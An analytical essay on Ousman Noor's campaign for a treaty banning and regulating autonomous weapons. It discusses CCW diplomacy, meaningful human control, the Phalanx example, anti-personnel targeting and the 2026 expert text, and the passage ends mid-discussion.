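# Ousman Noor's case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

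## Who is Ousman Noor, and what were governments arguing about?

Ousman Noor is a human rights barrister who lobbied governments from 2020 to 2023 for an international treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by processing sensor data, without further human intervention. Noor wanted the treaty to ban some of these weapons and regulate all the others. He worked from Geneva as Government Relations Manager of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups. Diplomats there discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Governments had been discussing the subject for six years when Noor took the job.

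### From detention cases to disarmament

Noor came to arms control from immigration law. Noor practised in London for ten years, held a teaching fellowship at the University of London and earned a master's degree in social anthropology from Oxford, according to the Research Society of International Law (RSIL), a legal research body in Pakistan that interviewed Noor in 2023. Much of the practice concerned people held in British immigration detention, and Noor founded the Habeas Corpus Project, a charity that represented detainees for free. The Bar Council's *Immigration detention barrister wins unlawful detention claim acting pro bono* describes one of the charity's cases. The High Court at first called the claim "totally without merit", but Noor persisted and won a ruling that the client's eight months in detention had been unlawful.

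The charity ran short of money and closed in December 2016. According to Legal Futures' *Asylum and detention specialist sets up BSB firm and law student project* (2017), Noor then opened a paying practice, King's Cross Barristers, and spent one day a week teaching at SOAS, University of London, where students helped detainees apply for legal aid.

Noor moved to Stop Killer Robots in 2020. In Jaay's *Ousman Noor on trial* (2025), an opinion piece strongly on his side, he describes the job as "basically a lobbyist for disarmament". He lobbied diplomats in Geneva and at the General Assembly in New York, and published an assessment after each round of talks. Some of his lobbying was public and blunt. When the United States announced a voluntary declaration on military AI in February 2023, he called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", in a post that Gizmodo (2023)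 reproduced. Lobbyists have no vote at these talks, and in November 2022 and May 2023 the presiding official sent campaigners out of the room before governments settled the final text.

The campaign gave Noor notice in October 2023, and the two sides disagree about why. The fullest account is *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots fired its government relations manager* (Poulson, 2023). Poulson discloses running a non-profit that had been a member of the campaign. On 14 October Noor posted a statement about Gaza on a personal account and sent it to contacts who included diplomats. On 27 October the campaign gave notice that Noor's employment would end on 31 January 2024. According to Noor, the notice gave the reason as "undertaking personal communications to key organisational stakeholders on a sensitive political issue". The exhibits behind Noor's account were not public when Poulson wrote, so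 this wording rests on Noor's quotation. Noor called the dismissal retaliation for speaking about Gaza, and suspected that the campaign wanted to protect its relationship with Austria. Austria firmly supported Israel and had just put forward the resolution on autonomous weapons that the campaign was lobbying for at the General Assembly. The campaign answered that it had dismissed no one for expressing views on the conflict.

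Noor's public work since then has been on Palestine. Web and news searches turn up no statement by Noor on autonomous weapons later than those from 2023.

### The texts

That case comes down to a handful of short pieces, four from the campaign's website and one interview:

- Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022), from July of that year, on a week of talks that ended with an empty report.
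- Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022), from November, on the annual meeting that took up that report.
- Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), from February, the sharpest statement of the objection to voluntary rules.
- Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), from May. The archived copy has no byline; Poulson attributes the article to Noor.
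- The interview with RSIL, which took place about a month after the May talks and contains most of the actual reasoning.

Noor signed the first three of the four articles. All four are campaign material, written within days of the events to put pressure on governments, so their accounts of who was to blame come from a party to the dispute. Their policy position also belongs more to the coalition than to Noor, its lobbyist. Two years after Noor left, Stop Killer Robots (2025), which by then spoke for more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries, was still asking the General Assembly for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, and still singling out systems that escape meaningful human control or that target people. Noor also says "we" in the interview, but has to answer objections on the spot, so the examples and replies can fairly be counted as Noor's own.

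### How an autonomous weapon works

The process has four steps.

1. A person activates the weapon, by launching it or by switching it on.
2. Its sensors gather data from the surroundings: heat, shape, movement, a radar return.
3. Software compares the data with a target profile, a stored pattern that someone chose beforehand to stand for the thing to be attacked.
4. When the data match the profile, the weapon fires. Nobody approves the shot.

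A drone with a remote pilot differs at the third step, where a person looks at the picture and decides that this particular vehicle is the target now. With an autonomous weapon, a person decides earlier and more generally that the target is anything within the weapon's reach that fits a pattern, for as long as the weapon runs.

Noor told RSIL that, as a result, the user "does not determine where, when or against what, force is applied". Taken literally, that goes too far, as Noor's own example of the Phalanx shows. The Phalanx is a gun system that warships carry against incoming missiles. It can select and engage a missile within seconds, faster than a sailor could, but the crew decide when it is on, its range limits where it can shoot, and there is generally little else on open water for it to hit. The user therefore knows a good deal about where, when and against what it will fire, but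 not the particular moment or object. Noor's treaty would depend on the phrase "meaningful human control", and the question behind that phrase is how much of this ignorance is tolerable.

None of the four steps requires artificial intelligence in the modern sense. A crude fixed rule for matching is enough, and Noor readily agreed that militaries had used such weapons lawfully for decades. The worry is about newer systems with fewer restrictions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* says that existing systems have been limited in type, operating time, area and environment, and that newer technology is loosening those limits. Human Rights Watch is a founding member of the campaign, so this is also the coalition's view.

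There is less disagreement about the definition itself than the length of the talks suggests. The International Committee of the Red Cross, as cited in The Tico Times' *Latin America Warns of the Urgent Need for Autonomous Weapons Legislation* (2023), describes weapons that "select targets and apply force to them without human intervention". A version current in November 2026, in allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), adds "once activated" and "further", which makes clear that a person activates the weapon. But the report that governments adopted in May 2023, after ten years of discussion, contained no working description of an autonomous weapon. Governments that wanted no rule had little reason to accept a definition, however it was worded, because it would determine which weapons any later rule covered.

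The official title of the talks also includes the word "lethal", and diplomats still use the abbreviation LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapons systems. Noor wanted to drop "lethal". Noor told RSIL that a weapon can be illegal without killing, if it is indiscriminate or designed to cause superfluous injury. According to Noor, most governments had come to agree, and the campaign had changed its own usage. The argument is a good one, and the CCW's own history supports it, since in 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind, which maim without killing. If a treaty covered only "lethal" systems, a manufacturer could also describe a weapon as disabling and argue that the treaty did not apply.

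### The law that already exists

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already governs every attack, including those that use autonomous weapons. The debate centers on a few of its duties. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions by checking what they are attacking and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Separate rules forbid weapons that nobody can aim at a specific target and weapons that cause needless suffering.

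A target profile might be built from the heat and outline of an army lorry. Matching this profile partly achieves distinction, though a farmer's surplus army lorry would match too. Proportionality is harder. The lorry gives the same reading on an empty road as it does beside a school, but an attack that is lawful on the road may be a crime beside the school. Since the profile contains no information about schools, the person who activates the weapon has to judge proportionality in advance for every place it might find a lorry. This is feasible for an hour over a stretch of desert, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a week in a city.

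Governments in the talks broadly accept that this law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree over whether it is enough. One argument that it is enough is that the duties fall on commanders and states whatever weapon they use, so a commander who cannot meet them with a given weapon may not use it. That is correct as a statement of the law, and the May 2023 report contained a version of it, which said that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of lawful use. Stop Killer Robots called that "a meaningless tautology". The complaint has force, because the rule leaves each military to set its own limits on the area a weapon covers and the hours it operates. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* states the underlying objection, that humanitarian and human rights law "were written for humans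 and not machines".

### The forum and its rule

The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a framework with separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. Its members can add a protocol when a new kind appears, so it was an obvious place to discuss autonomous weapons. Accounts differ on whether the talks began in 2013 or 2014. Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2026) explains that the members decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in 2014.

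A Group of Governmental Experts has done the detailed work since 2017. It is a conference of national delegations, not a panel of specialists, and in Noor's time it met for about ten days a year. Its chair drafts a report, the delegations argue over it, and what remains goes to the annual meeting of the CCW's members. Every five years, a larger review conference can set a new direction. The seventh met in November 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating binding rules.

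At each of these levels the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block any decision, including how long to meet. In November 2022 some delegations wanted 20 days of expert talks for the following year and Russia wanted 10. Stop Killer Robots reported that the argument ran for hours into a Friday evening and ended with 10 days. No state can use consensus to force through what it wants, but the rule favours whichever state wants least. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that by September 2026, 70 CCW members, more than half, favoured moving to negotiations. That would have been enough under majority voting, but consensus also required the other members to let negotiations go ahead.

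The rule has some merit because it keeps the major military powers in the talks, and any text they accepted would bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. Even Noor, who was calling the CCW a failed forum by July 2022, acknowledged in the RSIL interview that it had made detailed discussion possible, and that through it governments had reached "significant policy coherence" on the risks and the sorts of rules they needed.

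### Three camps

By the time of Noor's texts, governments fell into roughly three groups. The largest wanted a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join. Noor counted 91 such states in mid-2023 and named Pakistan as the first to call for one. A second group preferred non-binding principles, which states endorse without taking on legal duties. It included the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which jointly proposed this approach in March 2022. The group's best-known text is the declaration that Noor attacked in February 2023, which 32 states had endorsed by that November, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). A third group held that existing humanitarian law suffices. Russia was the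 firmest in this view and resisted any new prohibitions or regulations. India and Israel are harder to place, but Human Rights Watch (2021) named both, with Russia and the United States, as the states chiefly responsible for stopping a majority from opening treaty negotiations at the review conference of December 2021.

The first two groups agreed on more than their dispute suggests. In another signed article, Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022), Noor compared the written proposals from the March session and found "considerable overlap". Both groups accepted that humans must keep some form of control or judgement over these weapons, and both saw limits on time, area and target profile as ways to keep it. Noor noted a year later that the joint American proposal even recognised that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons altogether.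 The two groups disagreed mainly about whether the result should be legally binding.

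## Which weapons would Noor's treaty ban, and which would it regulate?

Noor's treaty would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the rest. The first ban covers weapons that, as Noor put it to RSIL, "cannot be used with meaningful human control". The second covers weapons that target people directly, mainly on grounds of law and human dignity. All other autonomous weapons, including some that navies have carried for decades, would stay legal under rules on how militaries test and use them.

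Diplomats call this design the two-tier approach. It was the coalition's policy before Noor did much to promote it. In 2020 Human Rights Watch, which then coordinated the campaign, described a treaty that would maintain human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons that operate without that control. By September 2026 some governments were applying the same standard. Switzerland told the expert talks it would judge their draft partly by whether it kept "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

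Noor argued that the treaty needed both tiers because without prohibitions there would be "no red line", and every autonomous weapon would be potentially permissible, even one that nobody could control. This doesn't strictly follow, because a treaty with a single rule requiring meaningful human control whenever such a weapon is used would make any use of an uncontrollable weapon unlawful.

A ban applies earlier than a rule on use, because it covers the designer and the buyer of the weapon. A rule on use applies to the commander on the day of the attack, and by then a company has designed the weapon, an army has bought it and someone may have sold it on. Noor came close to this argument elsewhere in the interview, warning that once states allow development and mass production starts, it would be very difficult to get rid of the weapons. This is a better reason for a ban than the red line.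 The second tier is needed because a controllable weapon can still do great harm if used carelessly.

### What the user has to know

In the RSIL interview, Noor described meaningful human control through a list of factors, and never defined it in a single sentence. The factors fall into two groups: what the user knows about the weapon, and what limits the user can place on it. Stop Killer Robots made the same division in September 2026, when its delegate told the talks that users need an "adequate functional understanding" of a system and must sufficiently limit its operation and effects.

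Noor named five qualities under the first heading but didn't explain them. Pakistan's delegate explained four of them at the same session, according to another United Nations transcript, and the definitions here build on those explanations.

- A weapon is *predictable* if its user can anticipate what it will do in a given place. If the user cannot, nobody can weigh the likely civilian harm before launching it.
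- It is *reliable* if it behaves that way consistently. An unreliable weapon may do what its user expects on the test range and on most missions, then attack something else on the next one.
- It is *understandable* if the user knows roughly how it works and, above all, what will set it off. A soldier who does not know that the target profile is only heat and outline will not think to check for a farmer's old army lorry.
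- It is *explainable* if someone can say afterwards why it attacked this particular object. Otherwise an army cannot tell a freak accident from a fault that will recur tomorrow.
- It is *traceable* if records show what the sensors detected, which settings applied and who chose them. Without records, investigators have little to work from.

Pakistan argued that people need predictability and reliability before an attack, to judge whether it will be lawful, and traceability and explainability afterwards, to find out what happened and who was responsible.

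Russia objected that it was still unclear what the terms meant and how anyone would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. Russia has never wanted new rules, so it may not have been eager to do that work, but the complaint is fair because none of the five terms comes with a threshold. A weapon that picks the wrong target once in a thousand times might be acceptable against missiles at sea but intolerable in a street.

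### What the user has to limit

The second group is limits on use. Noor mentioned the type of target, how long the weapon runs, the area it covers, the scale of force, the ability to deactivate it and the training of its operator.

The type of target matters because some objects change their status. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon with the bus in its target profile would hit it whether it was carrying soldiers or civilian passengers.

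Limits on time and area keep the user's information current. A commander who checks a valley for civilians in the morning learns little about the next valley, or about the same one a week later. A limit on the scale of force caps the damage from a mistake, since a weapon with a faulty profile will otherwise repeat the error until it runs out of ammunition. Deactivation lets people stop an attack when circumstances change. The other measures depend on training, because operators can't rely on limits they don't know how to set.

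Neither group of factors can replace the other. An ordinary landmine is about as predictable and explainable as a weapon can be, because it explodes when something presses on it. But it fails on the limits, because it may lie in the ground for years and the person who laid it doesn't know who will step on it. The opposite case is an opaque weapon used within tight limits in time and space. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a research group, called this "boxed autonomy" and pointed out that such limits may contain a weapon's bad effects without making it any more predictable.

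Noor's list had a long history in the campaign. Article 36 (2016), a British disarmament group, had proposed predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement and intervention, and accountability. Lawyers outside the campaign have reached similar conclusions. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), from the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, uses understanding, predictability, monitoring, effective intervention and responsibility as its criteria for human control. The factors are not unusual, but they are difficult to apply.

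### The Phalanx, and a weapon without limits

Noor's example of an acceptable weapon is the Phalanx ship gun. It is intended to target missiles, and Noor pointed to its limited range, the open water around it, its fixed running time and its trained supervisor. Together, these features address target type, area, duration and training.

The scale of force is limited to one gun with a finite supply of ammunition, and the supervisor can switch it off. The gun reacts to radar returns from fast objects heading for the ship. This rule is simple enough for a sailor to learn, so the gun is understandable and, on open water, largely predictable. The crew can explain a shot afterwards by pointing to the object's speed and course. The weapon is traceable as long as the ship keeps its radar and firing records.

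Two factors, deactivation and reliability, are weaker than Noor's account suggests. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Singapore's delegate used air defence as the example of a weapon that nobody can supervise shot by shot, because the threats arrive too fast. The Phalanx supervisor's off switch can prevent the next engagement but will seldom stop the current one. Reliability is weaker because the target profile, which stands for a missile, could also match a friendly aircraft flying fast towards the ship. The gun cannot identify the aircraft as friendly unless someone has built in a check. Without one, the crew would have to know that the aircraft was coming and switch the gun off beforehand.

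People therefore control the Phalanx mostly through what they decide before they turn it on. The empty sea around it does more to limit its effects than the human supervisor does. This is not a reason to ban it. The ICRC told the same session that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The Phalanx usually meets that requirement because of where it is, which creates a problem for Noor's first ban.

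Noor's contrasting case is a weapon released among civilians with no limits on what it targets, how long it runs or how much force it applies. It therefore fails on target type, duration, scale and area. It also fails on the knowledge factors, because however well the software works, nobody can predict what the weapon will meet in a city over an open-ended period. An operator's training is little help when there are no limits to set, and an off switch would help only if somebody noticed the error in time. The weapon's actions might still be traceable, but that would only help document an atrocity afterwards.

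Noor concluded that such a weapon is "probably" not under meaningful human control, which is strangely cautious given that it fails nearly every factor. It is also an easy case, because few armies would defend the attack and the existing law against indiscriminate attacks already forbids it. The disputed weapons lie in between, such as a drone that circles for several hours over a front line dotted with villages, looking for tanks. A government could use Noor's factors to decide what to ask about that drone, but not to decide how much weight to give each answer or how many bad answers would mean the drone lacks meaningful human control.

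### What does "cannot be used" mean?

The main difficulty is that the first ban covers weapons that *cannot* be used with meaningful human control, yet both of Noor's examples depend on how people use them. The Phalanx passes the test because a trained crew operates it on open water for a fixed period. The same gun, with the same radar and software, would fail if an army mounted it on a roof in a crowded city and left it running for a month. Noor moved from use to design within two sentences, saying that the unlimited weapon is "probably not being used with" control and is therefore "the type of system" that the campaign wanted to prohibit.

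Under a strict reading, the ban would cover only weapons that could never be used with control. Almost no weapon fits that description, and a manufacturer could escape the ban by showing a single controlled use, even ten seconds on an empty test range. A looser reading would ban any weapon that someone might use without control, including the Phalanx. The campaign usually calls for a ban on systems that, in Human Rights Watch's wording, "inherently" operate without meaningful human control. The word "inherently" rightly shifts attention to the design, but does not specify which designs would be banned.

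The best repair is for the treaty to ban designs whose effects users cannot predict or cannot limit, and to regulate the use of all other weapons. Lawyers would judge a design by the task it is meant for, which would close the test-range loophole. Singapore pointed out at the talks that it is already accepted practice to assess a weapon's effects by its "normal, intended, or expected use in combat".

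Under this version, the Phalanx's design is lawful both at sea and on the roof, but the people who left it running in the city have broken the rules on use. A weapon built to seek targets in towns, whose users cannot anticipate what it will attack there, is unlawful by design, even if it might be harmless in a desert. So is a weapon with no means of confining or stopping it. A third candidate for a ban is a weapon that keeps learning after launch and changes its own target profile. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that such changes make legal reviews before deployment meaningless, and wants binding prohibitions on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

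Earlier arms control agreements have used mixed rules of this kind. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons forbids air-delivered incendiary attacks on military targets located within a concentration of civilians, but does not ban the weapons altogether. According to a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, earlier two-tier agreements show that a prohibition does not need to rest on a clearly defined class of weapons. Noor could have accepted this point without giving up anything important.

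The Red Cross wording already achieves part of this. In August 2026 the ICRC urged governments to keep paragraph 32 of the experts' draft, which would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon when its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. This improves on Noor's phrase in two respects. It replaces "control", which people interpret in many ways, with two things that a weapons tester can examine. It also takes account of where and how a weapon is used. The December 2025 version, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), ties the duty to "the circumstances of their use", so it would restrict the Phalanx on the roof without affecting the Phalanx at sea.

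But paragraph 32 restricts only use. A company could build an unpredictable weapon, and an army could stockpile it, without breaching the paragraph. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is broader, since it would forbid states to "develop and use" weapons "designed or used" for that purpose. The same wording would close the gap for unpredictable weapons. It would also fit the approach the ICRC described to the talks, which is first to rule out the systems that are hardest to control and then to restrict the others.

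The United States called paragraph 32 unclear and said it duplicated the general duty to comply with humanitarian law, but said it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects. The charge of duplication is partly right, since the ICRC itself presents the paragraph as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The charge is less convincing against a ban on designs, because existing law leaves each state to review its own weapons, usually in private, and to decide for itself what counts as unpredictable.

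Some critics would drop the phrase "meaningful human control." An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blamed much of the failure of the talks on states' insistence on using the phrase to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. The examples above partly support this criticism, because the phrase expresses a treaty's purpose well enough but is a poor description of what the treaty bans.

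### Noor's list and the draft of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the governments in the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on their own list of elements for a possible instrument, with the consent of all 128 members of the CCW, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. The elements are not binding, and in November governments agreed to open a path towards an agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

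The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, renumbered the text more than once in the final week. In the draft that opened the week, paragraph 36 covered human control, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists its contents. Noor's factors appear in that draft as follows.

| Noor's factor | Place in the draft |
|---|---|
| Type of target | Paragraph 36 |
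| Duration | Paragraph 36 |
| Area | Paragraph 36 |
| Scale of force | Paragraph 36, as scale and number of engagements |
| Deactivation | Paragraph 36 |
| Trained operator | Paragraphs 39 and 44 |
| Understandable | Paragraphs 39 and 44 |
| Predictable, reliable, explainable, traceable | Paragraph 39 |

Paragraph 36 thus contained five of Noor's six limits and none of the five knowledge terms, though it still depended on those terms. Pakistan noted that the chair's revision required people to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that using it would be lawful, and they cannot do that if they cannot anticipate how the weapon will behave.

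The knowledge terms were disputed. The December 2025 version dropped an earlier requirement that effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for it to be restored. The chair had restored the four words by the summer, but Russia objected to them in September. A week later, In den Bosch presented the adopted elements, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Of Noor's five terms, this requirement is closest to "understandable", which is the vaguest.

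Paragraph 36 also had two elements that Noor's list lacks: a responsible chain of command, and a rule that only a human may change the weapon's targets and mission parameters. The December version of that rule explicitly mentioned real-time machine learning. The rule is a substantive addition because it addresses weapons that rewrite their own profiles in the field. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said before adoption that it read the paragraph more narrowly, as not ruling out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

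Delegates argued at length over word order. The draft's "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment" in the adopted elements. Israel had argued that the old order encouraged people to read the phrase as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. The United Kingdom wanted room for controls that are not themselves human, while Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Noor's own example of the Phalanx gives Israel some support, since nobody controls that weapon from moment to moment. The British position is harder to reconcile with Noor's test, which ultimately depends on what a person knows and can limit, so a software safeguard may help that person but cannot replace them.

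The bigger difference is that Noor's scheme bans any weapon that cannot meet the test, while paragraph 36 was a list of measures, and delegates did not agree that all of them were compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, but Canada said they were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options. Even on the ICRC's reading, the paragraph sets no numerical limits, so each military would still choose its own maximum area and running time. The campaign had much the same objection to existing law. Human Rights Watch had complained in January that the text did not make clear that a lack of control "warrants a prohibition", and it asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack control.

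One paragraph of the draft did cover the stages before use. It would have told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. The chair, In den Bosch, deleted it on 3 September. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening duties states already have. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion, and In den Bosch suggested that the paragraph might return in future negotiations.

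## Why ban weapons that target people, and who answers for what a machine does?

Noor's second ban covers autonomous weapons that "target humans directly", even when their users keep them under meaningful human control. A sentry gun shows what this adds to the first ban. Heyns (2013), in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the UN Human Rights Council, listed guard robots in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea that detected targets by infrared. Humans operated them, but they also had an "automatic mode". In that mode, such a gun would do well on most of Noor's control factors, because it stays in one place, it covers a small area that few civilians enter, and a soldier can switch it off. Noor would still ban it because its target profile represents a human being.

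Noor gave three reasons for banning weapons that target people, across several answers to RSIL. He argued that killing people on the basis of their data degrades their dignity, that a profile could select them by ethnicity, sex or age, and that cheap weapons of this kind would spread to armed groups and individuals. Only the first is an objection to the sentry gun itself, since the other two concern what people might do with similar weapons.

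### Dignity

Noor told RSIL that letting machines kill people on the basis of "biodata", without human control, is "degrading of human dignity". The campaign calls this digital dehumanisation, which Stop Killer Robots defines as reducing humans to data and then using the data in ways that harm them. Fifteen faith-based organisations told the May 2023 talks that it was "fundamentally repulsive", according to Stop Killer Robots. But the definition is broad enough to cover a bank's credit scores, so it can't explain what is special about weapons. Another problem is that the words "without human control" tie Noor's objection to the first ban, so the objection doesn't apply if a soldier controls the sentry gun.

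Heyns had a version that avoids this problem. He asked whether it was "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law of war and saved lives on average. He set out the view that a human being has to take that decision and bear the moral cost of each death. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, develops the point. It argues that dignity depends on the process behind a killing as well as the result, so its objection would apply even to weapons that never made a mistake. On this view, a machine cannot value a life or feel compassion, and its software treats the victim as data points.

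Much lawful killing in war already fails this test. An artillery crew that shells a grid square does not consider the individuals in it and seldom learns who they were. A person decides to fire the artillery, just as a person decides to switch on a sentry gun. But the artillery commander chooses a particular place and moment, and should know roughly who is there. The person who activates the gun chooses a pattern, and nobody thinks about the man who later matches it. This difference is real, but whether it justifies a ban depends on how much the manner of a death matters compared with the number of deaths.

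Governments have been reluctant to settle that question. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line". Less than two weeks later, the experts' final text no longer included a reference to ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch.

### Why a soldier and not a tank?

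Soldiers are lawful targets, and an enemy may kill them while they sleep or retreat, so the ban cannot rest on the victim's innocence. It covers only weapons that target people "directly", which leaves room for an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with its crew inside. That weapon searches for the heat and outline of a tank, and the crew die because they are in it, whereas a weapon aimed at soldiers searches for a human body.

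Dignity is a poor ground for distinguishing weapons that target people from weapons that target objects. When an autonomous weapon destroys a tank, nobody has weighed the lives of the crew either. A consistent dignity argument would extend to any autonomous weapon likely to kill people, including Israel's Harpy, which seeks out and destroys radars and may kill their operators.

The law of distinction is a better ground for banning weapons that target people. A tank remains a military object throughout a war, but a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. Heyns expected robots to have difficulty recognising surrender or such injuries, and to do worst in insurgencies, where often only a person's conduct shows that they are a fighter. A man lying wounded gives off much the same heat as one lying in ambush. The problem also arises with tanks, since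 their crews can surrender, but very few civilians drive them. Similarly, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles, although these also kill people.

Manufacturers could also exploit the word "directly" by claiming that a drone targets rifles or mobile phones and that the people carrying them are incidental. Human Rights Watch points out that targeting tools based on phone data cannot establish with certainty who has the phone. Stop Killer Robots (2021) used broader wording, calling for a ban on "all systems where sensors are used to target people". This would cover the phone-seeking drone, but an opponent could argue that it also covers the tank-hunting weapon.

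A simple test for separating the two cases is whether the army would still want to hit the object if nobody were near it. It would usually destroy an empty enemy tank, but it would not use a drone on a phone lying in a field, so the phone's owner is the real target. A treaty that used this test could keep the word "directly" without leaving much of a loophole.

### Profiles by ethnicity, sex or age

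Noor warned RSIL that someone could program a weapon to kill everyone of a certain colour, ethnicity, gender or age in a particular place. The four steps of an autonomous attack don't prevent this, because a person's face or build can serve as a target profile like any other pattern.

Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch also worry about unintended discrimination. The campaign has argued that anti-personnel systems would reproduce the sexism, racism and ableism in their data. Human Rights Watch cites tests of three commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs. Error rates never exceeded 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20 percent in one system and above 34 percent in the other two. The tests date from 2018 and concerned civilian software, so they are weak evidence about a weapon built today. A second example is harder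 to dismiss. A researcher found that a model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More data only increased the model's confidence in the wrong prediction.

More accurate software would reduce the danger of bias, but it would also make the deliberate massacre that Noor described easier to carry out, because that crime requires software that sorts people accurately. Better software therefore cannot remove both dangers, which is a fair reason to keep people out of target profiles altogether.

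### What does a treaty add if the killer ignores the law?

Most of Noor's examples of proliferation are already crimes. They include an individual attacking a school and killing the children of one skin colour, an armed group killing only the women of a city, and an assassin leaving a weapon waiting outside someone's workplace. If a treaty helps, it does so by making the weapons harder to get before an attack, since a ban will not deter a person prepared to commit these crimes.

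The ban has to cover more than use. Human Rights Watch wants it to include development and production, and Heyns's proposed moratorium also listed testing, assembly, transfer and acquisition. Kwik's *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* (2023) begins its account of how armed groups would obtain autonomous weapons with their dependence on suppliers. Heyns warned that criminals or armed groups could also intercept a state's own weapons. If armies never stock tested, mass-produced weapons for targeting people, nobody can steal those weapons from them or buy them second-hand.

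A ban on production would do much less to stop homemade weapons. Armed Groups and International Law's *A Match Made in Hell?* (2023) repeats a warning that autonomous weapons are "simple enough to be made as a classroom project". GIGA argues that their spread is impossible to monitor because they emerge from civilian AI, and cites Iran's drone programme as a case of commercial technology defeating export controls. Noor treated easy proliferation as a reason for urgency, but the easier a weapon is to build at home, the less a treaty can do about it. His claim that everyone will have these weapons "unless" states agree a treaty is therefore too strong, though a treaty might limit their number and quality.

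Another difficulty with the two-tier approach, which Noor did not discuss, is that legal weapons could be converted into banned ones. Anti-tank drones would remain legal, and turning one into a weapon against people might take little more than a new target profile. The second tier would need technical safeguards against this, such as locks on the software that holds the profile. A rule that only a human may change the targets would not help, because a human could deliberately make the banned change.

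Noor also appealed to the major military powers' self-interest. He told RSIL that they might gain a short-term advantage but would lose it once the software was available everywhere. Heyns had likewise written that the advantage was "not necessarily permanent". A government that expects its rivals to build the weapons regardless may still prefer a few years' lead to none. The final experts' text of September 2026 dropped its references to design and development, the stages at which a treaty could do the most to limit proliferation, and the November conference gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

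### Would machines fight more humanely?

RSIL's interviewer put the opposing case to Noor in Heyns's words: robots would not act out of "revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear", would not torture civilians unless someone programmed them to, and "do not rape". The quotation is accurate, and the rest of Heyns's report strengthens the case. Supporters of this case compare the machine with a human soldier, whose conduct is "not always a very high standard". A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot first to stay alive, but a robot has no life to protect, so it could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired. Better sensors could also prevent some mistakes that soldiers make in confusion.

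The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to make them comply with the law of war. Some experts argued that if robots complied with the law better than soldiers did, armies might have a duty to use them. On this view, banning autonomous weapons that target people would lead to more civilian deaths.

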